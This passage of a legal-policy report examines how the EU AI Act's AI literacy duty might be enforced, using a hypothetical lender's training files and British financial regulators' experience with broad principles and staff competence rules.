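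The Court also told national judges to identify the risks, with their likelihood and severity, and then assess whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art and the cost. Judges must look at the content of the measures, how the organisation applied them and what practical effect they had, not only at what it intended to do. An expert's report may be unnecessary if an independent authority has recently reviewed the measures, and such a report cannot decide the matter by itself. Neither the tax agency's written security policies nor the hack was therefore enough to prove whether its measures were appropriate.

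### How far the ruling carries over to Article 4

The ruling that an incident is not proof of a breach applies readily to Article 4, because both versions of the article impose a duty of effort. If a clerk sends a customer a figure that a chatbot invented, the authority has good reason to look into the firm's training, but the error alone does not show that the firm broke the law.

Article 4 contains no requirement to be able to demonstrate compliance, so the Court's main argument about the burden of proof does not apply here. The argument from compensation does not apply either, because the AI Act grants none. An authority that wants to act against a firm would therefore normally have to show that the firm took no measures or ignored the factors in the article.

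In an investigation, the practical difference may be small. The authority can demand information, and a firm that has trained its staff can easily describe what it did. If the firm describes nothing, the authority will reasonably conclude that it did no training. A customer who sues is in a harder position because she cannot see how the firm trains its clerks. The Court repeated in the Bulgarian case that national rules of evidence must not make it excessively difficult to exercise rights under EU law. That would help her only if Article 4 gives her a right, which is doubtful.

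The Court's method of examining measures partly applies to AI literacy. A judge could look at what a course contained and whether people attended it, and give little weight to a policy document that nobody applied. But the second stage of the method needs a standard to compare the measures with. The GDPR requires a level of security appropriate to the risk, and the original Article 4 referred to a sufficient level of AI literacy, while the amended article has no such standard. A judge can therefore check whether a bank considered its credit-scoring tool when planning its training, but has little basis for deciding whether the loan officers learned enough.

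Supporters of a strict reading could answer that a measure does not support the development of AI literacy if it teaches people nothing. That argument is strong against a video that staff left running while they answered email, but much weaker against a mediocre course, which still teaches them something.

The GDPR also applies directly to part of what staff do with AI. If a clerk pastes a client's bank statements into a public chatbot and the client sues for damages, the firm has to prove that its organisational measures were appropriate, and these will usually include instructions and training for staff. So a firm has a good reason to record what it told employees about client data, even though Article 4 of the AI Act does not require records.

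### Two files from the same firm

Suppose a consumer lender has 200 employees who all have an office chatbot, and ten credit officers also use a tool that scores loan applicants. An inspector asks what the firm has done about AI literacy. The firm might answer in one of two ways.

The thin file contains a link to a ten-minute video about AI in general, which the firm bought from a training company, and a list of the 192 employees who watched it to the end. The video does not mention credit scoring.

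The reasoned file starts with a three-page needs analysis, which lists the two systems, the people who use them and what could go wrong. All staff attended a 45-minute session on the chatbot, which covered invented facts, client data and who to ask for help. The ten credit officers spent four more hours on the scoring tool. They learned what the score depends on and which applicants the tool tends to score wrongly, and practised on old cases in which a colleague had rightly overruled the score. The file also describes how a new employee sent a customer repayment terms that the chatbot had made up. Her manager found that she had joined after the chatbot session, moved the session to the first week of employment, and asked a second person to check any letter that contains figures.

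The reasoned file costs more than the video, though not enormously more. The chatbot sessions take 150 hours of working time and the credit officers' course takes 40. If the analysis and review take another 20, the total is 210 hours, or about one hour per employee, compared with about 33 hours for the video. At an assumed labour cost of €35 an hour, the firm spends roughly €7,400 on the reasoned file and €1,200 on the video, before any fees for trainers or for the video itself.

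| Rule and group | Thin file | Reasoned file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Article 4, 190 chatbot users | Probably enough, if the video explains invented facts | Enough |
| Original Article 4, ten credit officers | Very likely a breach | Probably enough, but nobody defined "sufficient" |
| Amended Article 4, 190 chatbot users | Probably enough | Enough |
| Amended Article 4, ten credit officers | Uncertain | Enough |
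| Article 26(2), officers assigned to oversight | Very likely a breach, unless they learned the job elsewhere | Probably enough, but it depends on the officers themselves |

Under the original Article 4, the video might have been adequate for the 190 people who use only the chatbot, because the Commission, in its answer about ChatGPT, asked for little more than a warning about specific risks. But the credit officers saw the same ten-minute video as the receptionist, although their use of AI helps to decide who gets a loan, and a firm of 200 people could hardly call that its best effort. The reasoned file would have satisfied most inspectors, but one could still have argued that four hours did not produce a sufficient level of AI literacy, and the firm would have had no official standard to cite in reply.

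Under the amended article, the 190 chatbot users pose little problem for compliance. The eight people missing from the list probably do not matter either, because the firm offered them the video and does not have to guarantee any individual's literacy.

Whether the thin file is enough for the credit officers depends on the words "taking into account". The authority would argue that nothing in the file suggests the firm thought about the scoring tool or the applicants. The firm could reply that Article 4 does not require a file, and that it did consider the officers but decided that people with fifteen years in lending needed only a general introduction to AI. Since the authority probably bears the burden of proof, it would have to test this account, for example by asking the managers separately when they made the decision and why. The authority should win if they give no reason, but it would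 probably lose if they give a plausible one, even if the officers turned out to understand the tool poorly.

The reasoned file easily satisfies the amended article. The incident with the repayment terms even helps the firm, because the record shows that the firm looked for the cause and changed its practice.

However, keeping a reasoned file carries a legal risk. If the needs analysis had concluded that the credit officers did not understand the tool, and the firm had done nothing, the authority would have written proof of non-compliance. The firm with the thin file has made no such admission, so a cautious lawyer could advise a client to write down as little as possible. The Bundesnetzagentur's warning about the duty of care is a reason to keep fuller records, at least in Germany, where a firm may have to convince a civil court that it supervised its staff properly.

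From 2 December 2027, an inspector could ask under Article 26(2) who oversees the scoring tool and whether each overseer has the necessary competence, training and authority. The firm could not establish any of this with a list of people who watched a general video. It might avoid a finding of breach if it could show that its officers had learned to work with the tool in an earlier job or from its provider.

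The reasoned file is good but not conclusive evidence here. The inspector could question an officer and find that she cannot explain a score, or that her manager routinely reverses her when she overrules the tool. The inspector could also compare the file with the tool's logs, which Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep for at least six months where they control them. Interface would have firms add a documented assessment of each overseer's competence, which Article 26(2) does not expressly require.

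The firm has more to lose under Article 26(2). With an annual turnover of €40 million, it would normally count as a medium-sized enterprise and risk a fine of up to €1.2 million, or 3 per cent of turnover.

The lender's literacy duty for its scoring tool could depend on the tool's age. Under the amended Article 111(2), "this Regulation" applies to operators of older high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly, and the only exception is for the banned uses in Article 5. The lender could therefore argue that Article 4 does not cover its old scoring tool. The argument looks weak, because Article 113 has applied the literacy duty since February 2025 without any exception for high-risk systems. It would also be strange if the law required the lender to teach its receptionist about the chatbot but not its credit officers about the tool that scores applicants. No court has yet ruled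 on the point.

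## What happened when British financial regulators enforced broad principles?

British regulators have enforced duties about as open-ended as Article 4 against banks, insurers and brokers since the 1990s. For most of that time the enforcer was the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which became the country's sole financial regulator in December 2001 and closed in 2013. Its rulebook was based on eleven Principles for Businesses, which applied to global banks and two-person brokerages alike. Principle 2 required a firm to act with "due skill, care and diligence", and Principle 6 required it to pay due regard to its customers' interests and "treat them fairly". The FSA could fine or publicly censure a firm that broke a Principle, but it had to show that the firm was at fault, and customers could not sue for damages on a Principle alone.

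### The turn to principles

British regulators had used broad principles since 1990, but mostly as a frame for detailed rules (Black, Hopper and Band, *Making a success of Principles-based regulation*, 2007). In 1999 the chairman of the Financial Services Authority (FSA) assured investment bankers that it would bring few cases based on the Principles alone. In June 2006 its chief executive, John Tiner, withdrew that assurance and announced that the FSA would bring more such cases.

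One argument for broad principles is that precise rules can be evaded and can serve customers badly. In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008), Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, gives the example of a rule that firms must execute all orders of under 10,000 securities within one business day. Everybody understands the rule, but a firm can escape it by bundling orders together, and some customers would do better if the firm took longer. "Treat customers fairly" is much harder to evade, though the firm and the regulator must first agree on what it means.

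In April 2007 the FSA published a programme to rely more on principles and less on detailed rules. According to Compliance Week, it planned to reassess 80 per cent of its rules by the end of 2008, and Investment Executive reported that the new rulebook on dealing with customers would be about half as long as the old one. But the whole handbook still ran to several thousand pages a year later.

The FSA built its flagship initiative, Treating Customers Fairly, on Principle 6 without writing a new rule. The initiative set out six outcomes, including that customers receive suitable advice and face no unreasonable barriers when they want to switch or complain. Each firm had to work out what fairness meant in its own business, find the gaps, plan improvements and monitor them. The FSA gave firms until the end of March 2007 to start carrying out their plans. Firms therefore had a planning duty as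 well as a broad principle, and Article 4 lacks that kind of duty.

### From a principle to a penalty

The FSA usually began enforcing a Principle long before it proposed a fine. It explained the Principle through guidance, speeches, letters to chief executives and examples of good and poor practice. Supervisors visited the larger firms and told them what to correct. They referred serious problems to enforcement staff, who investigated and reported to the Regulatory Decisions Committee, a body inside the FSA. The committee sent the firm a warning notice, heard its reply and issued a decision notice with reasons and a penalty. The firm could then accept the penalty or take the case to the Financial Services and Markets Tribunal, which heard it afresh and required the FSA to prove it.

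Many firms settled. In one FSA notice, a firm accepted a £750,000 penalty, partly because its procedures for handling complaints about endowment policies were not appropriate or effective. In another, the FSA publicly censured Mandrake Associates under Principle 6 and several complaints rules, and said it would have sought £400,000 if the firm's finances had been stronger. Other firms could compare their own conduct with these notices, though Black and colleagues warn that a settlement is a compromise and therefore a poor guide to what a Principle means.

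The clearest example of what principles can do is the FSA's June 2005 action against Citigroup. Five of the bank's traders in London had built a program that placed sell orders for German government bonds on many European markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds, bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices, and disrupted several markets for days. No rule prohibited this, because nobody had thought of it. The FSA relied on Principle 2 and on Principle 3, which concerns a firm's organisation and risk controls. It fined the bank £4 million and took away its £9.96 million profit.

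Black treats the case as proof that principles help regulators deal with problems they failed to foresee. She and her colleagues were more critical in the earlier article. They noted that the FSA had read a duty of skill and care as a duty not to disrupt orderly markets, and that this standard might not have survived public consultation if the FSA had proposed it as a rule.

### Could the firm have known?

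The fairness objection is that a regulator should not punish a firm for something the firm could not have predicted was forbidden. Legal & General, a large insurer, tested this objection in a dispute over endowment mortgages. A borrower with such a mortgage pays the lender only interest and saves in an investment policy meant to repay the loan at the end. If the investments do badly, the policy falls short of the loan. Between 1997 and 1999 the insurer sold about 159,000 of these plans, including about 41,000 to customers its advisers had graded as "low risk".

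The main charge rested on a rule that firms must establish procedures "with a view to ensuring" that their staff follow the rules at all times. The FSA also cited an older principle of skill, care and diligence, but conceded that it added nothing. The procedures rule is close in form to the original Article 4. In January 2005, in *Legal & General Assurance Society Limited v The Financial Services Authority*, the Financial Services and Markets Tribunal accepted that such a duty is not absolute, so a few bad sales would not prove a breach.

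The advisers' form had three boxes for a customer's attitude to risk. Advisers recommended the endowment policy to customers in the lowest box, which was for people "not prepared to take risks with your investment". A predecessor of the FSA had examined a draft of the form in 1996 and raised no objection. Its supervisors visited in early 1999, put the share of unsuitable sales at about 5 per cent and gave the firm the mildest of three grades. On a second visit that summer, they put the share at 35 per cent on the same material, though the sales process had not changed. An inspector who had deferred to her manager in the winter was now working under someone else and applied her own stricter view.

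The two visits produced different verdicts on the same facts, so the rule failed the first test of meaningful enforcement. The tribunal also found little to measure the insurer against, concluding that there was "a lack of clarity about the standards" of the period. The FSA presented no evidence of what other firms were doing, its expert seemed to describe best practice rather than acceptable practice, and some of the guidance came out only in December 1999.

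It still found against the insurer. The form was likely to mislead, and both the company and the regulator should have noticed. An internal bulletin from July 1999 had called the risk category and the recommended product "contradictory". Advisers had also filled in the forms with stock phrases, which outside reviewers or supervisors had already criticised. These defects were so basic that changing standards hardly mattered.

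The other half of the FSA's case, that the insurer had mis-sold policies on a large scale, mostly failed. Accountants had reviewed 250 sales, received answers from 152 customers and identified 60 who "may" have bought an unsuitable policy. The FSA's committee dropped the "may" and reported a mis-selling rate of 39 per cent. *L and G's Fight Against FSA Continues* (2005), an article on an advice site, reports that the tribunal considered only eight of the 60 cases proven and puts the cost of the six-week hearing at about £5 million.

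In May 2005, in *Legal and General Assurance Society Ltd v FSA*, the Financial Services and Markets Tribunal cut the insurer's penalty from £1.1 million to £575,000. Its reasons included the FSA's earlier attitude and the shortcomings of its process. Almost five years had passed since the FSA referred the case to its enforcement staff.

The fairness objection therefore succeeded in part. The FSA won where it found a contradiction in the firm's own papers, but lost where its case depended on a judgement about what individual customers had understood. An authority enforcing Article 4 would probably also do best with such a contradiction, for example a course that taught loan officers that the scoring tool is never wrong.

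The FSA's general answer was a test of foreseeability. Tiner accepted in 2006 that a firm must be able to predict a breach when it acts, but held that the firm need not have known, as long as it would have realised the risk had it thought about the question. Black and colleagues doubted that this would give firms the confidence to find their own ways of complying. They preferred a defence for firms that had taken all reasonable steps to interpret a Principle in good faith. They also distinguished certainty about what a rule means from predictability about how the regulator will react. Firms can live with some uncertainty about meaning if they know the regulator will respect an honest and reasonable reading, but the two Legal & General visits gave them little reason to expect that.

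### Compensation on top of the rules

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's loan repayments if, for example, illness keeps them from working. British banks sold it widely under detailed rules. Tens of thousands of customers complained, and the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, upheld 89 per cent of the PPI complaints it received in the year to March 2009.

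In August 2010 the FSA told firms how to judge these complaints. It listed common failings in past sales, drawing partly on the Principles, and advised firms to consider redress for affected customers who had never complained. The British Bankers' Association challenged this in court, arguing that since customers could not sue over a breach of a Principle, a breach could not entitle them to compensation either. It also argued that where the FSA had written specific rules, firms only had to obey those rules.

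Mr Justice Ouseley rejected both arguments in the High Court case *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority* (2011). The bar on lawsuits only stopped customers from claiming damages in court. The ombudsman had to decide what was "fair and reasonable", and could hardly do that without the Principles. On the second argument, he described the Principles as the "ever present substrata" to which the FSA had added specific rules. A specific rule applied a Principle to one situation but did not cover everything the Principle required.

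For example, some customers paid for the whole policy in advance, and those who repaid their loan early did not get a proportionate refund. The rules required a written summary of the policy, but the FSA now took the view that a salesman who described the policy aloud might also have to mention the refund terms. The judge agreed that this went further than the rules but held it lawful. He was also impressed by the FSA's evidence that no specific rule prohibited selling a policy to somebody the seller knew could never claim on it.

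The ruling had limits. The FSA accepted that it could not use a Principle to contradict a specific rule, and an ombudsman who ruled against a firm that had followed the specific rules would have to explain why. The court did not decide whether the Principles were too vague to be fair, because the banks had dropped their legal certainty argument.

The banks did not appeal. According to a later official count, firms paid PPI customers about £38 billion between 2011 and the end of 2019. Not all of this was due to the Principles, because many of the sales also broke specific rules or ordinary insurance law. Even so, the total is far larger than any fine in this history. The money came through a process, which Article 4 lacks, that customers can start for free and that does not require the regulator to prove a breach at each firm.

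### What the financial crisis changed

Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, suffered a run in September 2007, five months after the FSA launched its programme. A parliamentary committee called the FSA's supervision of the bank a "substantial failure of regulation". In March 2009 the FSA's new chief executive, Hector Sants, conceded that a pure principles-based regime had limits and that the approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". *FSA admits weakness of 'principles-based' regulation*, in Professional Adviser, reported that he wanted the FSA to concentrate on outcomes, with more branch visits and mystery shopping, in which an inspector poses as a customer, and fewer detailed reviews of firms' management information. The FSA kept the Principles but changed how closely it supervised firms.

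Academic defenders of principles-based regulation thought this was the right lesson. Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, acknowledged that the approach's reputation had been badly damaged but noted that detailed rules had done little better. Cristie Ford, a Canadian law professor, argued in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (2010) that principles remained workable if regulators had enough staff, information and independence to stand up to the industry.

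The international comparison partly supports them, since the more rule-bound United States had the crisis too. But principles and weak supervision are partly linked. Black and colleagues had themselves pointed out that a precise rule helps an inspector or compliance officer stand up to a stubborn manager, because nobody can argue about what it means. A vague duty therefore needs stronger supervisors than a clear one. The Dutch AFM, with four planned posts for the whole AI Act, would have trouble meeting Ford's conditions.

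### Black's seven paradoxes

Black described seven ways in which broad principles can produce the opposite of what their supporters expect, and the British record supports most of them.

First, a general principle can become a detailed rule in practice, and outsiders cannot read that rule if the interpretation is unpublished. London's junior stock market had no written minimum for the shares a company must offer to the public, but the exchange used a rule of thumb of 10 per cent. Under Treating Customers Fairly, some firms likewise found that supervisors expected particular things of them, and customer focus groups and mystery shopping gradually came to look like requirements.

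The second paradox is that plain language, which was supposed to make duties easier to communicate, can make them harder to communicate. The FSA explained its Principles in so many speeches and papers that compliance staff searched each one for hints. In a 2007 case against the Nationwide building society, the FSA relied on an earlier report about information security that was not formal guidance. The Financial Services Practitioner Panel, which represents the industry, noted in *The Practitioner Panel welcomes FSA paper on Principles-based regulation* that firms had been asking for greater clarity.

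The evidence for the third paradox, that freedom makes firms cautious, is more mixed. Firms copied one another's fairness programmes and treated most guidance as binding. But sellers of PPI relied on the detailed rules and gave the Principles little weight until the ombudsman and the FSA made breaches expensive. Vague principles seem to make firms cautious only where they expect enforcement.

The fourth paradox is that regulators can also become timid. The mild grade for Legal & General and the supervision of Northern Rock fit it well, and Citigroup is the main exception. Black expected regulators to be timid where politicians give little support to tough action, as they did in the years before the crisis.

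Principles also rely on a firm's internal controls and can overload them. Legal & General had a unit that checked its advisers' forms. Consultants who reviewed the unit's work in 1999 would have rejected 40 per cent of the forms that advisers had sent in directly and 46 per cent of those that supervisors had already checked. The unit could not have caught the central problem anyway, because it used the same risk categories as the advisers. Similarly, an employer that tests its staff on its own inadequate AI course would not detect the course's flaws.

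The sixth paradox concerns ethics. Principles should encourage a firm to ask what is right, but they also push it to calculate which breaches matter most, and that calculation can displace the ethical question. Sants's remark about people without principles is consistent with this, but the evidence is thin because none of these cases shows what managers were thinking.

Black calls trust the ultimate paradox because principles are meant to build it between firm and regulator, yet they work only if it already exists. The FSA damaged that trust by promising restraint in 1999 and reversing its position in 2006, and the insurer and the banks both ended up in litigation. Trust also needs regular contact, but Black and colleagues noted that most firms dealt with the FSA through a call centre.

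### The Consumer Duty

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the FSA's successor for conduct matters, returned to broad principles in July 2023 with the Consumer Duty. It added a twelfth Principle: "A firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers." The wording is as open as anything in the FSA's list, but the FCA supplemented it with rules on products, price, customer understanding and customer support, and with more than a hundred pages of guidance explaining them. The FCA judges a firm by what one could reasonably expect of a prudent firm in the same business, so firms don't have to guarantee good outcomes.

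Two requirements make the Consumer Duty easier to supervise than the old Principles. Firms must collect data on the results their customers get and act on what they find. A firm that sold something like PPI would have to look at how many buyers claim and how many claims it rejects. At least once a year, the board must also review and approve a report on whether customers are getting good outcomes. An inspector can ask for the report, compare it with the data and ask the directors why they approved it. Neither version of Article 4 includes similar requirements. Customer outcomes are also easier to measure than literacy, since an insurer knows how many claims it refused.

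The FCA still finds gaps in how firms meet vulnerable customers' needs. Professional Adviser's *FCA spotlights vulnerability in latest Consumer Duty review* (2026) reported "encouraging steps" but more work to do. Marjolaine Quirke of TFAS Compliance Services expects less red tape and a higher risk of enforcement. Quirke's *The Consumer Duty crossroads* (2026) calls this year's round of board reports a "critical crossroads", though compliance firms have an interest in such warnings.

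Enforcement of the Consumer Duty has been slow. In July 2026, three years after the Duty took effect, the FCA was investigating 11 potential breaches, according to Investment Week's *'Gloves are off' as FCA investigates 11 potential breaches of Consumer Duty* (2026). It is unclear whether any has since ended in a fine. Legal & General waited more than three years between referral to enforcement and a decision notice. At that pace, the first contested decisions under the Duty would come towards the end of the decade.

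## How have financial regulators policed staff competence?

British financial firms must also have competent staff, a narrower duty that resembles AI literacy more closely than the Principles do. In 2005 the FSA's *Training and Competence*, part of its rulebook, expressed this duty as five commitments. Employees should be competent and remain so, the firm should supervise them appropriately and review their competence regularly, and the level of competence should suit the nature of the business. The FSA let firms decide how to meet these commitments.

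The FSA then proposed to replace the commitments with one rule for every authorised firm, according to Professional Adviser's *FSA to shift T&C to MiFID requirement*. The rule, which comes from EU investment law and is still in force, requires firms to employ people with the "skills, knowledge and expertise necessary" for their responsibilities. This is close to the AI Act's "skills, knowledge and understanding". Firms wanted to know what "expertise" meant, but Compliance Monitor's *T&C still looks to exams* reported that the FSA would only call it a "subset" of competence.

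For many employees the duty is still that open. For those who advise customers, regulators have added a good deal of detail.

### What a British firm must do

The FCA's *TC 2 Competence* sets out the current rules, which apply to a list of activities such as giving investment advice. A firm may let a new adviser start work before it has judged her competent, but it must supervise her. The FCA expects much closer supervision until then, and clear criteria for when it can be reduced. The firm may not judge her competent until she has demonstrated competence in practice and passed every part of any qualification her job requires. She normally has 48 months to complete the qualification, and must stop advising if she does not. For some activities, such as advice on derivatives, she needs the whole qualification before she starts.

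Firms must keep reviewing employees' competence, regularly and frequently, and act on what they find. The FCA also advises firms to check whether their training is effective. Mortgage staff must know nine listed subjects, including land registers and how to judge whether a borrower can repay, and a firm cannot rely on years of experience alone as proof of this knowledge.

An inspector can ask for details such as the date an adviser started, her supervisor's name, her examination results and the grounds for declaring her competent. Customers cannot enforce these requirements, because the FCA's *Training and Competence* (2024) expressly denies private persons the right to sue over a breach.

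### Stricter rules for investment advisers

The biggest change came on 31 December 2012 with the Retail Distribution Review, a reform of the market for investment advice. It raised the qualification advisers needed and required them to complete 35 hours of training a year, at least 21 in structured activities such as courses. Each year, an accredited professional body must verify that the adviser meets these requirements and issue a statement of professional standing. The firm must also tell the FCA if it significantly doubts the competence of an adviser it had previously approved.

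An inspector can check most of this in minutes. The FCA says firms are unlikely to be able to count very short online courses towards the 35 hours unless they add up to a sensible block. A ten-minute video might satisfy Article 4, but it probably wouldn't count towards the 35 hours on its own.

Advisers complied with the qualification rule. By July 2013, 97 per cent had the required qualification, up from less than half in 2010, according to the FCA (2013). The rest were recent entrants who were still studying.

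The number of advisers fell from 41,000 in 2011 to 31,000 in December 2012, before the rules took effect, according to figures from the advisers' trade association published in the Australian magazine ifa. It had risen to 32,690 by July 2013, and the FCA thought advisers were re-entering the market. The trade journalist Reichman later reported, in *Adviser numbers up 5%, official figures show*, that specialist advice firms had 22,557 advisers, 10 per cent more than on the eve of the reform.

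The banks did not resume advice in the same way. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in 2014 that Santander UK had cut its advisers from about 800 to about 100 and stopped advising customers with less than £50,000 to invest. Martin Wheatley, then head of the FCA, admitted to a parliamentary committee that people with smaller portfolios were not getting the service they used to, Reichman reported in *Wheatley*.

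It is hard to say how much of this the examinations caused. The same reform stopped product providers from paying commission to advisers, which removed the income that had made small customers worth serving. Santander had also just received poor results from the regulator's undercover checks.

There is less evidence on the quality of advice. Two years after the reform, the FCA reported in *Early indications that reforms of financial advice are working* that advisers were offering an increasingly professional service. The FCA was judging a reform it had inherited from its predecessor, and it described the findings as an early look. They don't show whether customers got better advice because advisers knew more, because advisers no longer earned commission, or because the weakest advisers had left.

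Regulators have since relaxed some of the detailed requirements. In December 2025 the FCA abolished a minimum of 15 training hours a year for insurance and funeral plan staff. It argued that most of them would still need at least that much, but that the minimum was too high for some roles and far too low for others. Firms supported the change, but the Chartered Insurance Institute, a professional body, and many individuals strongly opposed it because they feared lower standards. Employees presumably also had a practical reason to oppose it, since a legal minimum helps them persuade reluctant managers to give them time for training.

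The FCA's reasoning resembles the European Commission's case against a uniform AI literacy duty, but the FCA dropped only the required number of hours and still requires staff to be competent.

### The European rule for investment staff

Article 25(1) of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms to "ensure and demonstrate" to the authorities on request that people who advise or inform clients have the necessary knowledge and competence. Like Article 4, it does not define the necessary level, but it puts the burden of proof on the firm, which Article 4 does not.

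The law also instructed ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, to write criteria. Under ESMA's *Guidelines for the assessment of knowledge and competence* (2017), a person is competent if she has an appropriate qualification and at least six months of successful experience. Someone who lacks one or both can work with clients for up to four years under a supervisor, who takes responsibility for the advice and signs the report explaining why it suits the client. Firms must review their staff at least once a year and send records to the authority on request. Advisers must meet a higher standard than staff who only provide information. A receptionist who hands out brochures is exempt.

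ESMA therefore made competence checkable by defining it as a qualification plus experience. Someone with either can still give bad advice, but an inspector can verify both. ESMA let Member States choose the qualifications because their education systems differ so much. It considered accepting five years' experience from existing staff, but decided that they needed a qualification too. ESMA's *Guidelines for the assessment of knowledge and competence* (2015), which explains these choices, concludes that the benefits would outweigh the costs, without quantifying either.

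ESMA has since written similar guidelines for firms that sell crypto-assets, and Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF (2026), has applied them since 28 July 2026. Staff must pass an assessment before they inform clients. They also need, for example, either an 80-hour qualification and six months of supervised work, or a year of supervised work. Their yearly training must include an examination.

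These guidelines also cover automated advice. If a crypto firm answers clients' questions by machine, the people who decide the content must meet the same standard as staff who talk to clients, and those who choose the settings must know enough to ensure the right information reaches the right people. So a crypto firm with a client chatbot has a stricter duty towards these employees under financial rules than under Article 4.

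The EU is moving towards fixed training hours for investment advisers just as Britain has moved away from them for insurance staff. According to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026), the European Parliament approved a package of reforms on 23 June 2026 that will require advisers to provide certificates or comparable evidence of their expertise and of at least 15 hours of training a year. Another law firm, Linklaters, expects most of the package to apply from about the second quarter of 2029 (*EU Retail Investment Strategy*, 2026).

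### Santander's training course

In March 2014 the FCA fined Santander UK £12,377,800 for failings in the investment advice it gave in its branches. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) shows how a regulator can trace bad advice back to bad training.

The case began in 2012 with mystery shopping and a review of customer files. Reviews by the bank, its consultants and the FCA found that between 35 and 42 per cent of the recommendations they examined were unsuitable or of unclear suitability. One adviser recommended a medium- to long-term investment to a customer who wanted the money back in three or four years, and admitted in the meeting that the product was not short term.

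The FCA identified the training of new advisers as one cause. They had to study at home and pass a test on the first day of their course. The personnel department had set the pass mark at 70 per cent without asking the compliance department, although the bank's other courses required 80. With a pass mark of 80 per cent, 41 per cent of the advisers who completed the course in the third quarter of 2011 would have failed the test. The course was rushed and did not cover the computer system that advisers used in customer meetings. Of the advisers the bank asked, 80 per cent said this had left them unprepared for the job. One had to keep phoning colleagues to find out how to complete a sale.

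In the same period, Santander was spending heavily to get its advisers through the new qualification. An adviser could therefore have held the right certificate but been unable to use the bank's own system. This is the main weakness of fixed qualifications as evidence of competence.

The bank's internal checks did not reveal the problem either. Its quality department largely ticked boxes to confirm that advisers had followed the sales process. When consultants re-examined 41 of its files, they disagreed with the department in 37 per cent of cases. Few customers complained, so a regulator that waited for complaints would have had little reason to investigate.

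Inadequate training was only one of six failings that the FCA listed under Principle 9, which requires suitable advice. The others included weak monitoring and poor questions about customers' attitude to risk. The FCA also found a breach of the Principle on clear communication.

### Training against money laundering

Banks must train their staff to spot money laundering, but the law leaves most of the content open. American banks must provide "ongoing training for appropriate persons". Britain's 2017 regulations require banks to take appropriate measures to make relevant employees aware of the law and to train them regularly in recognising suspicious transactions. The British rule is close to Article 4 in form, but it specifies a task that the training must cover and requires a written record.

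In January 2023 the FCA fined Al Rayan Bank £4,023,600. Between 2015 and 2017 the bank had accepted money without properly checking its source, and its failure to train staff in handling large deposits made this worse. The FCA had visited and warned the bank. However, the fine was formally for a breach of Principle 3, on controls, and the FCA (2023) based that breach on missing policies and procedures. The FCA fined Guaranty Trust Bank £7.6 million in the same week. OCCRP's *UK* (2023), a report by a network of investigative journalists, mentions untrained staff in both cases.

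The American action against TD Bank was far larger. On 10 October 2024 the bank agreed to pay several authorities $3.1 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024). That was more than the $2.3 billion it earned in 2023. A record $1.3 billion of the total was for FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau.

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) lists poor training as one of a bank's five failures. The bank had not taught staff about laundering methods and risks that it knew its own products carried. But FinCEN relied mainly on things it could count. The bank had let trillions of dollars pass through unmonitored, filed more than 6,000 suspicious activity reports late, and spent about a tenth as much on anti-money-laundering controls as comparable banks.

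One customer group moved hundreds of millions of dollars through the bank, mostly in cash. Branch staff noticed and repeatedly sent internal reports about the group, until the bank's anti-money-laundering department told them to stop for periods of up to six months. Some branch staff also accepted other people's identity documents from a man they recognized. More training would hardly have solved either problem, because the staff who sent the reports already knew what to look for, and those who accepted the documents knew they weren't his.

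In September 2013, FinCEN penalised TD Bank for failing to report a Ponzi scheme and named insufficient training as a cause. That did not prevent a similar finding about training in 2024, when, according to FinCEN, the bank also had to accept an independent monitor and a review of individual employees' part in the failures.

None of these four penalties rested on training alone. A smaller or older case might, but regulators rarely have reason to bring a case on that basis. Training bad enough to matter usually leads to unsuitable sales or missing reports, which are easier to prove and carry heavier penalties. The poor training then helps to explain why those failures happened.

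### Making a named person answerable

After the financial crisis, Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and to almost all other financial firms since December 2019. Senior managers need the regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but it must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Below this level, firms must certify every year that employees who could do significant harm, including investment advisers, are fit for their jobs, which includes being competent.

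Regulators have imposed few penalties on senior managers, and the best-known ones had nothing to do with staff training. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not making sure that a supplier was ready for a transfer of customer accounts, which went badly wrong in 2018.

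A case under the rules that preceded the regime dealt more directly with competence. In 2016 the FCA found that the money laundering reporting officer of Sonali Bank's British subsidiary seriously lacked competence and capability. It penalised him and banned him from such posts at regulated firms. He was responsible for his own work in a defined role, so the FCA did not have to show what the bank's other employees knew.

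The regime may have effects beyond the penalties it imposes, because a manager who could be fined has a reason to ask awkward questions about training, but the published cases cannot confirm this.

### What AI supervisors lack

| Feature | Investment adviser in Britain | Clerk who uses a chatbot in the EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing | The firm needs authorisation, and the regulator can count its advisers | No permission needed, and no register of users |
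| Repeated contact | Letters, visits, file reviews and mystery shopping | Usually none before a complaint or an incident |
| Named responsibility | Yearly certification, with a senior manager answerable for the area | None under Article 4 |
| Fixed qualification | An approved examination and 35 hours of training a year | None |

Repeated contact between regulators and firms probably mattered most in the cases above. In 2011 the regulator wrote to Santander about the suitability of its advice. The bank replied that its processes worked well, although its own consultants had found that only 58 per cent of the sales they sampled were suitable. The FCA later treated this misleading reply as making the failings more serious. An authority dealing with a firm for the first time has no earlier assurances to use as evidence against it.

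Fixed qualifications made breaches easy to recognise, but they are expensive and require agreement on what people should know. They make sense only when the activity is a large part of someone's job. An investment adviser can spend 35 hours a year on training because advice is her profession. That would be too much for a clerk who uses a chatbot for a few letters a week, and requiring it would probably lead her employer to ban the chatbot.

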